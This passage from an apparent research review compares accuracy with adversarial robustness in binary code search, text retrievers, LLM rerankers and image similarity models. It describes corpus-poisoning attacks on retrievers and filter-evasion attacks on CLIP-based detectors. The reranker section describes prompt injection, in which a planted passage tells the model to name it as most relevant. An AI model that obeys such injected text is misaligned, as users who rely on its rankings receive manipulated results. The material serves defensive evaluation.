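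GSIZE and GEDIT show this most clearly. The attack can add blocks to a function but can't remove any, so it can't make a large function look like a small one. Capozzi and colleagues say this is why targeted attacks on these methods did poorly. An attacker who could merge blocks would not have this problem.

They suspect a similar gap behind Catalog1's result, writing that their rewrites probably can't change its representation effectively. A small calculation shows why this is likely. Catalog1 estimates Jaccard similarity, the number of sequences two functions share divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose the query has 100 distinct byte sequences. It shares 40 with a correct version, which also has 100, and 10 with a wrong function of the same size. The scores are

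$$\frac{40}{160}=0.25 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{10}{190}\approx 0.05$$

Now the attacker inserts code that adds 100 new sequences, none of which appear in either function. The scores fall to 40/260 ≈ 0.15 and 10/290 ≈ 0.03, but the correct version still comes first. To change the order, the attacker has to break the shared sequences, for example by replacing instructions with equivalent ones or by using different registers. If only 5 of the 40 survive, with no code inserted, the correct version scores 5/195 ≈ 0.03 and falls behind the wrong function, which still shares 10 sequences and scores 10/190 ≈ 0.05.

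The attack did not include rewrites that replace instructions in this way. It mostly leaves long stretches of the original bytes intact, and the unaltered original is one of the four correct answers, so Catalog1 should usually find at least that one. At least one correct version stayed in the top ten in about 80% of attacked queries. Catalog1 was only slightly harder than jTrans to steer towards a chosen target, at 43% against 45%, although it started from a higher base. Its result is good evidence that a simple method can survive an attack that defeats every learned model tested, but weak evidence that Catalog1 would survive an attacker who knew how it worked.

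### Later studies

In *Fool Me If You Can*, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested some of the missing rewrites. They made 9,565 altered versions of 620 compiled programs, using eight kinds of change that preserve what the code does. They tested Gemini, SAFE and Trex, which Capozzi and colleagues had also attacked, along with Genius, Asm2Vec and BinShot. In this study, the models judged pairs of functions instead of searching a pool, so recall here means the share of matching pairs that a model recognised.

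The next table gives recall before and after two of these changes. In-place changes replace or reorder instructions and swap registers, adding little or no code. Block reordering moves whole blocks elsewhere in the program.

| Model | In-place changes | Block reordering |
|---|---|---|
| BinShot | 0.95 → 0.27 | 0.97 → 0.04 |
| Genius | 0.94 → 0.56 | 0.95 → 0.91 |
| Trex | 0.91 → 0.83 | 0.90 → 0.86 |
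| Gemini | 0.89 → 0.55 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
| Asm2Vec | 0.82 → 0.73 | 0.70 → 0.69 |
| SAFE | 0.78 → 0.51 | 0.76 → 0.70 |

BinShot had the highest clean recall of the six models, but its recall fell furthest in both tests, to almost nothing under block reordering. The other five models don't follow this pattern. Under block reordering, their ranking stayed nearly the same as on clean data, with a rank correlation of 0.9. Including BinShot lowers that correlation to 0.09. For in-place changes, the correlation across all six models is −0.14.

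Uhm and colleagues trace the failure to BinShot's reliance on instructions. It has no information about the control-flow graph, so moving blocks around removes the order it depends on. Genius and Gemini use the graph, which this change leaves intact. But when Uhm and colleagues combined two obfuscation techniques that rewrite the graph with one that only replaces instructions with equivalents, recall fell from 0.95 to about 0.27 for Genius and from 0.91 to about 0.18 for Gemini, while BinShot was relatively robust. Trex is the same general type of language model as BinShot, but it handled in-place changes much better. Uhm and colleagues think this is because its training included execution traces. If they are right, training data mattered more here than architecture or clean accuracy.

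Most of these changes were made without querying the model, so the tests resemble Capozzi and colleagues' random control more than their attack. Uhm and colleagues also built an attack on BinShot that uses the model's scores to make unrelated functions look alike. With at most 20 added instructions, it succeeded in 61% to 98% of cases, depending on the function it imitated, and with 40, in at least 94%. They didn't run this attack directly against the other five models, so the results don't show whether BinShot is unusually vulnerable to it.

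The more accurate model on clean data also differs between the two studies, so an analyst choosing between SAFE and Gemini on clean accuracy would pick a different one depending on which paper they read. In Capozzi and colleagues' tests, SAFE had a clean recall of 0.94, against 0.71 for Gemini. Uhm and colleagues found the opposite, with 0.78 for SAFE and 0.89 for Gemini before the in-place changes. The tasks were different, and Capozzi and colleagues used an alternative implementation of Gemini.

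The robustness ranking also changed between studies. In *Unveiling the Fragility of Binary Code Similarity Detection via Targeted Attacks* (July 2026), Chen, Zhu and colleagues reran Capozzi and colleagues' targeted attack on the same eight models and two newer ones, VexIR2Vec and CLAP. They took functions from the same software projects but chose complex ones, which averaged between about 440 and 920 instructions depending on the compiler settings. Under the strictest criterion, which requires all four versions of the target to be in the top ten, the attack's success rate against Trex fell from 41% in the original study to 0% in the rerun. The rate fell from 49% to 16% against GMN but rose from 11% to 26% against ZEEK, which had been the hardest to attack. BinFinder was the easiest to attack in both studies.

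The correlation between the two sets of success rates is only about 0.4, even though the attack, the pool size and the eight models were the same. Chen and colleagues do not report clean recall, so we can't test the reversal directly with their results. If we use the clean recall figures from the original study, the more accurate models were slightly harder to attack in the rerun, with a correlation of about −0.2 between clean recall and attack success. Those figures come from much shorter functions, so this check is rough, but it suggests that the reversal in the targeted results, the strongest in the original study, may depend on which functions the researchers sampled.

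Chen and colleagues' main contribution is a faster attack. It estimates which parts of a function matter most to a model's score, instead of removing every instruction in turn, and it copies code from the target function into branches that never run. *Explainer-guided Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Binary Code Similarity Detection Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) described an earlier version that covered only jTrans, SAFE, Gemini and GMN. In the 2026 study, the new method raised success rates by only about four percentage points on average.

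Of the two newer models, CLAP was much easier to fool than VexIR2Vec. The new attack brought all four versions of the target into the top ten for 38% of queries against CLAP, but only 4% against VexIR2Vec. VexIR2Vec was also the hardest to fool with attacks built for other models. Chen and colleagues suggest that both newer models capture deeper meaning in the code, which would explain why those attacks did poorly against them. Without clean recall for the same functions, it's impossible to tell whether VexIR2Vec is both accurate and robust or trades accuracy for robustness, as GEDIT does.

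## Text retrieval: the ranking depends on the attack

The support forum's engineers are choosing between text retrievers, and researchers have attacked several that rank high on public leaderboards. Li and colleagues found that some very accurate models were also very hard to poison. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2025), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, poisoned every model they tried, and their figures show almost no connection between clean accuracy and robustness. The results differ largely because the attackers in the two studies had different tasks.

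### One attack on eight retrievers

Much of the work on corpus poisoning builds on an attack that Zhong and colleagues introduced in 2023, which adapts an older technique, HotFlip. The attacker starts with a passage of arbitrary tokens and uses the model's gradient to estimate how each possible replacement token would change the passage's similarity to a set of questions. The attacker then tries the most promising replacements, keeps the best one and repeats. Three members of Li's team reproduced this attack in 2025, and the 2026 study uses their optimised version.

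In that study, the attacker has the model's parameters and a set of training questions. The attacker sorts the questions into 10 or 50 clusters and writes one 50-token document for each cluster. The attack succeeds on a new question if at least one planted document appears in the top 20 results. Li and colleagues ran the attack with five random seeds on three datasets: NQ (questions about Wikipedia), MS MARCO (web searches) and HotpotQA (questions that usually need two Wikipedia passages).

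The table gives each model's clean nDCG@10 and then the attack's success rate with 50 documents. The BEIR column is the clean average over 13 varied datasets.

| Model | BEIR | NQ | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.649 | 0.649, 5.2% | 0.437, 0.3% | 0.768, 11.0% |
| GTE | 0.628 | 0.668, 0% | 0.460, 0% | 0.730, 0% |
| Linq | 0.622 | 0.704, 14.8% | 0.449, 0.7% | 0.764, 43.8% |
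| DIVER | 0.535 | 0.542, 20.7% | 0.314, 8.4% | 0.658, 13.5% |
| ReasonIR | 0.527 | 0.526, 3.8% | 0.322, 0.1% | 0.628, 0.7% |
| BGE-M3 | 0.503 | 0.606, 21.2% | 0.384, 6.1% | 0.695, 55.0% |
| ReasonEmbed | 0.483 | 0.607, 11.9% | 0.323, 10.1% | 0.444, 24.1% |
| Contriever | 0.473 | 0.498, 94.8% | 0.407, 89.3% | 0.638, 99.5% |

Contriever and BGE-M3 are smaller encoder models. The other six are adapted large language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

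GTE was the most accurate model on MS MARCO and the hardest to poison on every dataset. Contriever had the lowest BEIR average and was by far the easiest to poison, partly because it scores by dot product, which gives higher scores to documents with very long vectors. Among the other models, clean accuracy matched resistance less closely. Linq had the best clean score on NQ but ranked fifth in resistance to the attack there and sixth of eight on HotpotQA.

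Spearman's correlation between clean nDCG and robustness is 0.45 on NQ, 0.40 on MS MARCO and 0.14 on HotpotQA. With only eight models, chance could easily produce correlations of this size. The BEIR average correlates more strongly with robustness across the three datasets, at 0.67, but this is below the 0.74 needed for significance and falls to 0.31 without the two encoders. On a different leaderboard, BRIGHT, which uses questions that require reasoning, ReasonEmbed leads by a wide margin, but it ranks only fifth for robustness.

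So the relationship is positive but weak, whereas in binary code search the strongest attacks produced a negative one.

These results assume the attacker has the model. When Li and colleagues took documents written to attack one model and used them against another, the success rate stayed below 1% for every pair of models, even when Contriever was the target.

Attacks on a single known question can transfer much better. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) built one passage per question using OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. On average across eight models, these passages reached the top five 74% of the time. Passages built with the smallest Qwen3 model worked well on related models but only 10% of the time on OpenAI's model. Ben-Tov and Sharif also found that transfer was mostly limited to related models. Keeping the retriever's identity secret therefore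 offers some protection, but relying on it would be risky.

### Typos and synonyms

Li and colleagues also altered the queries in ways that ordinary users might, and the models' ranking changed. On MS MARCO, misspelling one word per query lowered nDCG by about 42% for Contriever and about 27% for DIVER and ReasonEmbed, but by only 6% to 12% for Qwen3, Linq and GTE. Swapping two words at random lowered Contriever's score on NQ by only about 3%, a smaller drop than for several of the larger models. Replacing a word with a synonym lowered every model's score on MS MARCO by 22% to 27%.

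These are relative drops, and Contriever's clean score on MS MARCO is well above DIVER's. After a typo, both have an nDCG of about 0.23. GTE was again the most stable model overall. The three models specialised for reasoning had no consistent advantage, although ReasonIR was the second hardest to poison.

### An attacker who targets one subject

The seller of dubious repair services only needs to appear in searches about repairs. Ben-Tov and Sharif focus on this kind of attacker, who knows the subject of the target queries but not their exact wording. They chose eight subjects from the MS MARCO queries, including Harry Potter, mortgages and vaccines. They gave the attacker half of the queries on each subject and tested the attack on the other half.

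Each planted passage had to open with a fixed message, such as a disparaging remark about Harry Potter. The attacker could then add about 100 tokens of any kind. The attack, GASLITE, chooses these tokens to bring the passage *p* as close as possible to the known queries *Q*. If *E* is the embedding, the average similarity is

$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}E(q)\cdot E(p)=\bar q\cdot E(p)$$

where *q̄* is the average of the query vectors. The attacker can therefore calculate one average vector in advance and search for text that matches it. With several passages to plant, the attacker first divides the queries into clusters and repeats the search for each.

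GASLITE improves on the 2023 attack by changing several tokens per round and averaging the gradient over slightly altered versions of the passage, since a single gradient doesn't reliably predict the effect of swapping whole tokens. It also rejects changes that produce different tokens once the passage is saved as text and split into tokens again. For example, if the search picks "un" and "able" as separate tokens, the retriever may treat "unable" as one token with a quite different effect. A short GASLITE ending for the Harry Potter message reads "So wizard tickets ideally ages Radcliffe trilogy typically 194 movies".

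The next table covers nine retrievers and a collection of 8.8 million passages. An attack succeeds if a planted passage appears in the top ten. The "any subject" attacker targets all MS MARCO queries at once. The last column gives results for a simulated, ideal version of that attack, in which the attacker plants the average vectors directly instead of having to find text for them.

| Model | Clean nDCG@10 | One subject, 10 passages | Any subject, 100 passages | Any subject, ideal attack |
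|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | 0.4179 | 70% | 9.5% | 47% |
| Arctic | 0.4177 | 79% | 18.6% | 81% |
| GTR-T5 | 0.4115 | 45% | 3.4% | 11% |
| multi-qa-MPNet | 0.4073 | 56% | 5.7% | 19% |
| Contriever-MS | 0.4072 | 100% | 53.9% | 62% |
| all-MPNet | 0.3974 | 27% | 0.5% | 1% |
| ANCE | 0.3876 | 61% | 12.9% | 39% |
| MiniLM | 0.3653 | 38% | 0.9% | 1% |
| Contriever | 0.2055 | 100% | 93.6% | 96% |

Ten passages are about one in 880,000, and they were enough to reach most of the test queries on six of the nine models. (Contriever-MS is the version that Li's team tested. The plain Contriever is the only one of the nine that did not train on MS MARCO, which explains its low clean score.)

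Clean accuracy is almost uncorrelated with robustness here, at −0.03 for the attacker with one subject and 0.07 for the attacker with any subject. Among the five models that score by cosine similarity, the correlation for the attacker with one subject is −0.8. E5 and Arctic are the most accurate of the five and the easiest to poison, while all-MPNet and MiniLM are the least accurate and the hardest to poison. Two unrelated rankings of five models would show a correlation this strong about 13% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the more accurate models are less robust. Eight of the nine clean scores also lie within about five points of each other, which makes any correlation hard to detect.

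The models' order does stay mostly the same when the attacker targets any subject instead of one, with only E5 and ANCE swapping ranks. Robustness to this kind of attack therefore looks like a fairly stable property of each model, but the clean score doesn't predict it.

Ben-Tov and Sharif also tested three models from the top of MTEB, a widely used leaderboard for embedding models. With ten passages on one subject, the attack succeeded on 20% of queries against Stella, 43% against Qwen3 and 53% against GTE-ModernBERT. They describe Qwen3 and GTE-ModernBERT as about as vulnerable as the average of the original nine models. That average is 64%, or 54% without the two Contriever models, so Qwen3 did somewhat better than average. Stella did better than all nine, but the engineers would still be unhappy to see the seller's posts in a fifth of the relevant searches.

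### Why Qwen3 looks strong in one study and ordinary in the other

Part of the answer is that the two studies tested different models. Li's team tested the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 retriever, while Ben-Tov and Sharif tested the 0.6-billion-parameter version. Li's GTE model also has 7 billion parameters and a different design from GTE-ModernBERT. When Li's team compared three sizes of Qwen3, the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 25% for the smallest to 11% for the largest, though on NQ the middle size did slightly better than the largest. Size helps, but even the smallest model looked less vulnerable to 50 documents on HotpotQA than to ten GASLITE passages on a single subject.

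The breadth of the target matters much more. When the attacker knew the exact query, GASLITE put a planted passage first every time on all nine original models. Against all-MPNet, its success fell to 27% for queries on one subject and 0.5% for queries on any subject, even though the attacker could plant more passages as the target broadened. Li's team used the broadest task, in which 50 documents have to cover thousands of unseen questions.

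Qwen3 had no advantage against the narrow attack that Chang and colleagues tested. Their attacker plants one passage for one known query and can see the embeddings the model returns but not its parameters. The attacker samples thousands of ten-token openings for the passage, keeps the best-scoring fifth, and samples the next batch from tokens common among those. After at most 30 rounds, the passage almost always ranked in the top five on a set of financial questions for all eight models, including the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. An attack through OpenAI's paid service cost about $0.21 per query.

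Chang and colleagues conclude that high-performing embedding models "do not confer robustness". That is right for this attacker, but the attack is too strong to rank the models by robustness.

Results from broad attacks also undermine Li's conclusion that retrievers built on large language models resist poisoning better than encoders. Li tested only two encoders, and one was the exceptionally fragile Contriever. On the same MS MARCO collection, GASLITE with 100 passages succeeded on 0.9% of queries against MiniLM, an encoder with 23 million parameters, and 0.5% against all-MPNet. These figures aren't strictly comparable with Li's, since GASLITE's passages had to carry a message and reach the top ten instead of the top 20. But they are close to Qwen3's 0.3% and well below BGE-M3's 6.1%, so a model doesn't need billions of parameters to resist a broad attack.

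The strength of the attack can also change how the models rank. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared nine models using one passage and one subject. The plain Contriever ranked third most robust under the 2023 attack, which succeeded on only 2% of queries, but least robust under GASLITE, which succeeded on 99.9%. The older attack does worse mainly because many of the tokens it chooses change when the passage is converted to ordinary text.

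A related problem is that each step of an attack takes more computation on a large model. *TROPT* (2026) compared 14 search methods on four embedding models and allowed 600 times as much computation against the largest Qwen3 as against MiniLM, so that a standard method could take roughly the same number of steps on each. Methods that came closer to the target vector also got their passages into the top ten more often, and the two rankings of methods had a correlation of about 0.95. Giving every model the same computing time would therefore allow fewer steps against the large ones and tend to make them look safer than they are. Ben-Tov and Sharif suspect that something like this contributed to Stella's good result.

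### What a success rate of zero means

GTE's 0% in Li's study held for all three datasets and both attack budgets. Allowing for rounding, the planted documents reached the top 20 for fewer than two of NQ's 3,452 test questions on average. Either GTE is remarkably robust or the attack didn't work properly on it.

Li and colleagues treat the result as robustness but leave its cause open. They tried to reproduce it in the smallest Qwen3 model by adding two features that might explain it: more evenly spread embeddings and letting each word influence the words before it as well as after it, as GTE does. Neither change made the model consistently more robust. However, they describe the effect of spreading the embeddings only for altered queries, so that experiment has little bearing on poisoning. GTE's developers haven't published enough about its training to determine the cause.

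Some evidence suggests that GTE's robustness is real, since it was also the most stable model under typos and rewording, and those tests don't depend on the attacker's search method. But a document that repeats a question would surely rank high for that question, so some planted texts must work against GTE. The search may just have failed to find texts that work for many questions at once.

The ideal attack in the table above suggests how much of a model's robustness would remain against a better search method. For MiniLM, the ideal attack would reach only 1.3% of queries, so GASLITE's 0.9% is close to the most this strategy could achieve, and the model is robust to this kind of attack. For Arctic, the ideal attack would reach 81% of queries, but GASLITE reached only 18.6%. Most of Arctic's apparent robustness therefore comes from the difficulty of finding suitable text, and a better search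 method could remove it.

Li's team could run the same check on GTE without generating any text, by inserting the average vector of each cluster and counting how many top-20 lists it enters. A count near zero would be good evidence that GTE is robust to broad attacks. A high count would mean that GTE is safe only because nobody has yet found text that produces such vectors. Until someone runs this check, GTE is a promising choice for the forum, but its 0% doesn't guarantee that it will resist other attacks.

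### False posts that are simply relevant

Most of the planted texts above are strings of odd words that exploit how a particular model computes its embeddings. The repair seller could also write a readable post saying that a certain fault code means the whole machine needs replacing, when it needs a new fuse. Because this post is relevant to the customer's question, an accurate retriever should rank it high, and might do so more reliably than a poor one.

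One of Ben-Tov and Sharif's simplest attacks comes close to testing this. It adds the target query to the attacker's message without adapting anything to the model. The resulting passage reached the top ten for 31% to 96% of queries, depending on the retriever. Among the eight models trained on MS MARCO, those with higher clean nDCG tended to return it more often, with a correlation of 0.82. The plain Contriever has the lowest clean score but the highest attack success rate, and including it reduces the correlation to 0.27. Of the newer models, Qwen3 returned the passage in the top ten for every query and in first place for 98%.

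The passages in this test open with an unrelated toxic remark, so they are unlike the plausible falsehoods a seller would write. Readable text did much worse when it had to cover a whole subject. Ben-Tov and Sharif hid the disparaging remark about Harry Potter in the seven novels and asked a chatbot 20 questions about the character. The plain remark reached the top three for 5% of questions, compared with 65% for GASLITE's versions. In another test, ten copies of an advertisement for an invented phone never appeared in the top ten for phone-buying queries, but optimised versions did for 76%. Even a language model's summary of the best genuine results reached only 18% of Harry Potter queries and 2% of mortgage queries.

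It is easier to plant a false answer to one particular question. Chang and colleagues report that an earlier method, which puts the question in front of a false passage, made a language model give the attacker's answer to 58% of NQ questions with only one planted document per question. Models also differ in how often they repeat what they retrieve. In *Needle-in-RAG* (2026), openly available models such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 often gave answers that matched the planted evidence on NQ, while GPT-5 mini mostly declined to answer.

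Genuine documents that closely match the query provide some protection against the attack. On MS MARCO, Chang and colleagues found that the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity to the query of 0.82 when their attack failed and 0.75 when it succeeded. The seller's attack would therefore work best for faults that few customers have written about.

None of these experiments gave the same well-written falsehoods to both strong and weak retrievers, so it isn't known how much accuracy increases this risk. A good retriever is probably about as likely to find a relevant false passage as a relevant true one, because its training rewards relevance and doesn't indicate which passages are true.

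### Rerankers and injected instructions

Many search systems add a second stage, a reranker that reads the query and the retrieved passages and reorders the passages by relevance. Large language models do this well, but they also tend to follow instructions, so an attacker can try to manipulate the ranking by writing instructions into a passage. Qian and colleagues reported in 2025 that larger and more capable models were easier to manipulate this way. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended those experiments in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*.

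In the main ranking test, a standard keyword-matching method (BM25) retrieves passages for web queries, and a language model reranks the top 100. The attacker adds one of two instructions to every irrelevant passage. One tells the model to name that passage as the most relevant, and the other redefines relevance in the passage's favour. The table shows nine of the 15 rerankers. Their nDCG@10 scores after the attack are averaged over both instructions, each placed at the start or the end of the passage.

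| Reranker | Clean | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Flan-T5-Large | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Across all 15 models, the correlation between clean and post-attack nDCG is −0.62, which is statistically significant. Without the two Flan-T5 models, it is −0.66. The more accurate models tended to have worse rankings after the attack, not just larger drops. The models come from only a few families, so they amount to fewer than 15 independent cases, but this reversal is still much clearer than any in the retriever studies.

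BM25 alone scores 0.51. After the attack, every reranker except the two Flan-T5 models scored lower, so the forum would have had better rankings with BM25 alone.

Flan-T5-XL and LLaMA-3.1-8B had the same clean score to four decimal places, but LLaMA lost 41 points under attack and Flan-T5-XL lost none. Yin and colleagues suggest that Flan-T5's design helps, because a separate encoder reads the whole input in both directions before the model produces an answer. That would make the model less prone to favour whatever comes last. They didn't test this explanation, and the Flan-T5 models also differ from the others in their training. (Gemma-3-1B lost nothing either, but its rankings were poor to begin with.)

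Flan-T5's result has the same weakness as GTE's. The two instructions were fixed in advance rather than adapted to Flan-T5, so a different text might work. The attack also required control of every irrelevant passage, which a real attacker would rarely have. In a narrower test with two passages, the instruction to choose the injected one worked on LLaMA-3.3-70B in all 4,096 trials and on Flan-T5-XL in about 4%.

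An injected instruction has no effect unless the passage containing it reaches the language model. Yin and colleagues put their instructions into passages that BM25 had already retrieved. Chang and colleagues planted a passage containing only instructions, and it never reached the top five for ordinary queries in any of 11 collections. When they added a short optimised opening of five to ten tokens, the passage almost always reached the top five in seven of those collections.

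## Image similarity, place recognition and face matching: accurate models that collapse and robust ones that lose little

The code and text studies compared models trained in the ordinary way. For images, several teams have fine-tuned an accurate model on adversarial images and measured it before and after, which can directly show a trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness.

### Agreeing with people about which images look alike

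*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) mainly studies CLIP, a widely used model trained on captioned images to give a picture and its description similar embeddings. The paper's main test uses NIGHTS, a dataset of image triplets for which people judged which of two images looks more like a third, the reference. The model's answer is the image whose embedding has the higher cosine similarity to that of the reference, and its score is the share of triplets on which its answer matches people's. Random guessing would score 50%.

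The attacker knows the model's parameters and alters the reference image. Each colour value in the image runs from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change each one by at most 4, written 4/255, which a person would hardly notice.

A second test is landmark retrieval. The queries are 70 photographs of Oxford landmarks, and the model has to find other pictures of the same landmark in a collection of about 5,000. The attacker uses the same pixel budget to move the query's embedding as far as possible from the original. The score is mean average precision, which is the share of correct results among everything ranked at or above each correct picture, averaged over pictures and then over queries.

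Croce and colleagues compared CLIP with several other models. DINO was trained on images without captions. DreamSim joins the embeddings of three such models and was trained further on the NIGHTS judgements. R-LPIPS is an adversarially trained version of an older similarity measure, and LipSim's design limits how far a small change to an image can move its embedding. The two robust versions of CLIP were fine-tuned with different methods, explained below. Scores in the table are percentages.

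| Model | Human judgements, clean | Attacked | Landmarks, clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.5 | 44.5 | 0.8 |
| DINO | 90.2 | 1.1 | 36.6 | 1.0 |
| CLIP | 87.2 | 0.0 | 44.7 | 0.9 |
| Robust CLIP, supervised | 92.3 | 81.9 | 34.1 | 32.1 |
| Robust CLIP, unsupervised | 90.6 | 74.3 | 42.2 | 33.4 |
| Robust DINO | 90.9 | 72.2 | 33.0 | 30.6 |
| LipSim, first version | 86.6 | 8.6 | 14.7 | 6.4 |
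| LipSim, tuned on NIGHTS | 85.1 | 32.8 | 13.9 | 7.7 |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6 | 16.2 | 7.5 | 2.4 |

Ordinary CLIP was the best of these models at finding landmarks, but its score fell from 44.7 to 0.9 under attack. DreamSim, the best at predicting human judgements, failed just as completely. A designer who chose either model for its score on clean data would have a system that anyone with the model's parameters could defeat.

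Robust fine-tuning changed this, with a modest loss in clean performance. The version of CLIP with unsupervised robust fine-tuning lost 2.5 points on clean landmark retrieval and scored 33.4 under attack. The loss was larger on a similar set of Paris landmarks, where ordinary CLIP scored 74.6 on clean images and the fine-tuned version scored 64.1. Under attack, the fine-tuned version scored 58.6 and ordinary CLIP scored 2.4.

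Robust fine-tuning even improved the clean score on the human judgements, by 3 to 7 points for each of the four CLIP networks that Croce and colleagues tried and by less than a point for DINO. They suggest that training against invisible changes makes a model rely less on patterns people can't see and more on features people also use, such as shape.

One of their experiments supports this. They started from a grey image and adjusted its pixels until its embedding matched that of a photograph. With ordinary CLIP, the result looked like noise, but its embedding had an average similarity of 0.99 to the photograph's. With the robust versions, the result was a recognisable copy of the photograph.

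The improvement doesn't extend to every clean test. When Croce and colleagues trained the models further on NIGHTS, ordinary CLIP reached 95.4% and the robust versions 95.3% and 95.0%, so the advantage disappeared. Ordinary CLIP seems able to learn from human judgements what robust fine-tuning had supplied. On THINGS, where the task is to pick the odd one out of three images, the unsupervised robust version beat ordinary CLIP by only half a point and the supervised one did worse than ordinary CLIP.

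Even robust models can do worse than random guessing, which would score 50%. LipSim and R-LPIPS scored well below that on the attacked judgements. On BAPPS, a second set of human judgements about small distorted image patches, the robust CLIP models in the table also fell below 50%, to 19.0% and 26.8%.

The high scores on NIGHTS seem to be real. For the unsupervised version, running the attack for 1,000 steps instead of 100 left the score at 74.3%, and an attack that doesn't use gradients didn't fool the model on any more triplets. For the supervised version, a large enough pixel change brought the score to zero, as it should if the attack works properly.

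### Why fine-tuning without labels kept more accuracy

Both fine-tuning methods use photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 classes. The supervised method, TeCoA, also uses the class labels. An attack alters each photograph so that its embedding matches its class name less well, and training then improves the match.

The unsupervised method, FARE, ignores the labels. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model, φ₀, and trains a new model, φ, to reduce the loss

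$$L = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|\varphi_0(x) - \varphi(x+\delta)\|^2$$

Here *x* is the clean image and *δ* is the attacker's change, limited to *ε* per colour value. The loss is the squared distance between the original model's position for the clean image and the new model's position for the attacked one. In the email example, rewording moved the scam from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.96, 0.28), so the loss would be 0.16² + 0.32² ≈ 0.13. Training would push the reworded scam back towards (0.8, 0.6).

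The difference matters for images that share a label. If two photographs show different churches, the supervised loss is low as long as both match the word "church", even if their embeddings become almost identical. The unsupervised loss keeps the embeddings apart because they were apart in the original model. Finding a particular landmark depends on such distinctions, which ImageNet's class names don't capture.

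The classification results fit this explanation. The supervised version was better at naming ImageNet classes, at 67.1% against 62.6%, but worse on 13 other classification datasets, at 56.2% against 60.2%. (Both were well below ordinary CLIP, so the usual trade-off appears in classification.)

The gap was largest in a filter for pornographic images, which gives each image the class of its nearest neighbour among 1,500 labelled images. With one CLIP network, the ordinary model recognised 92.6% of unaltered pornographic images and the unsupervised version 94.8%, but the supervised version recognised only 32.2%. With the network used in the table above, the supervised version recognised 79.0% and the unsupervised version 92.2%.

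An attacker also has a realistic motive to fool this filter, which is to get a banned picture accepted. Croce and colleagues assumed that the attacker has the image model but not the labelled collection. The attacker changes each colour value in the banned picture by up to 8 steps to move its embedding towards those of 16 harmless pictures. Under this attack, ordinary CLIP recognised 4.2% of the banned pictures, DreamSim 5.4% and the unsupervised robust version 75.0%.

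The same attack worked on a detector that the non-profit LAION used to clean a public training dataset of billions of images. The detection rate dropped from 99.6% to 28.2%, or to zero if the attacker also had access to the small classifier on top of the detector's CLIP model. Rejecting any picture flagged by either the LAION detector or robust CLIP raised detection under attack to 91.0%, but it also rejected about a tenth of harmless pictures, compared with about 2% for the LAION detector alone.

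### Place recognition: from 90% to nothing with one step per pixel

In *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026) attacked SuperVLAD and BoQ, two accurate models that locate a robot or vehicle from its camera image. Both models are publicly available, so an attacker could easily obtain their parameters.

Recall@1 here is the share of queries for which the top-ranked picture is correct. On four test sets, clean recall@1 ranged from 69% to 92% for SuperVLAD and from 75% to 94% for BoQ. With an adversarial change of 1/255, SuperVLAD's recall@1 fell to 0% on all four sets and BoQ's fell to at most 0.2%.

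The attack alters the query over 20 steps to increase its distance to the nearest correct picture relative to its distance to the nearest wrong one. Many training losses stop at zero once the correct picture is closer by a safe margin. Attacking such a loss would give no gradient for the queries the model handles best, so Kira and colleagues attack the raw difference between the two distances instead.

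Their defence, anchored fine-tuning, starts from the released model. Each training batch has 20 places with four pictures each, and one picture of each place serves as the query. For each query, the procedure finds the five nearest pictures of other places and the hardest match, which is the picture of the same place whose embedding is farthest away. It then attacks the query in five steps, trying to make the hardest match rank below those five pictures.

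Next, it updates the model to reduce the sum of three losses:

$$L = L_{\text{clean}} + L_{\text{rank}} + \|f(x') - f_0(x)\|^2$$

*L*_clean is the loss from the model's original training, computed on unaltered pictures. *L*_rank is high when the attacked query *x′* is closer to a wrong picture than to its hardest match. It uses a smooth version of the match's rank,

$$\tilde r = 1 + \sum_{n} \sigma\!\left(\frac{d(x',p)-d(x',n)}{0.05}\right)$$

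where *d* is the distance between embeddings, *p* is the hardest match, *n* runs over the five wrong pictures, and the function σ rises from 0 to 1. A wrong picture that is 0.1 closer than the match adds 0.88 to the rank, and one that is 0.1 farther away adds 0.12. An exact count would jump from one whole number to the next and give training no gradient. The loss becomes substantial when the smooth rank passes 1.5.

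The last term, the anchor, applies FARE's loss to place recognition. It pulls the attacked query towards the position that the frozen original model *f*₀ gave the clean query.

Kira and colleagues train the model for one pass without attacks, then gradually raise the attack budget to 4/255 over the next five passes. Every three passes, they test the model on a separate validation set. They keep the most robust version that has lost no more than five points of clean recall, a limit they set before the experiments.

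The table gives recall@1 in percent, first for SuperVLAD and then for BoQ. The last two columns show results under a stronger, 100-step attack.

| Test set | Original, clean | Fine-tuned, clean | Fine-tuned, 2/255 | Fine-tuned, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitts30k | 92.3, 93.7 | 90.7, 91.3 | 76.4, 78.8 | 50.1, 54.0 |
| MSLS | 68.9, 74.5 | 59.4, 65.1 | 38.0, 45.5 | 14.8, 21.7 |
| SPED | 90.0, 92.6 | 68.9, 69.0 | 45.1, 47.5 | 22.4, 23.6 |
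| Nordland | 85.7, 90.7 | 68.7, 71.9 | 24.7, 27.6 | 3.7, 4.9 |

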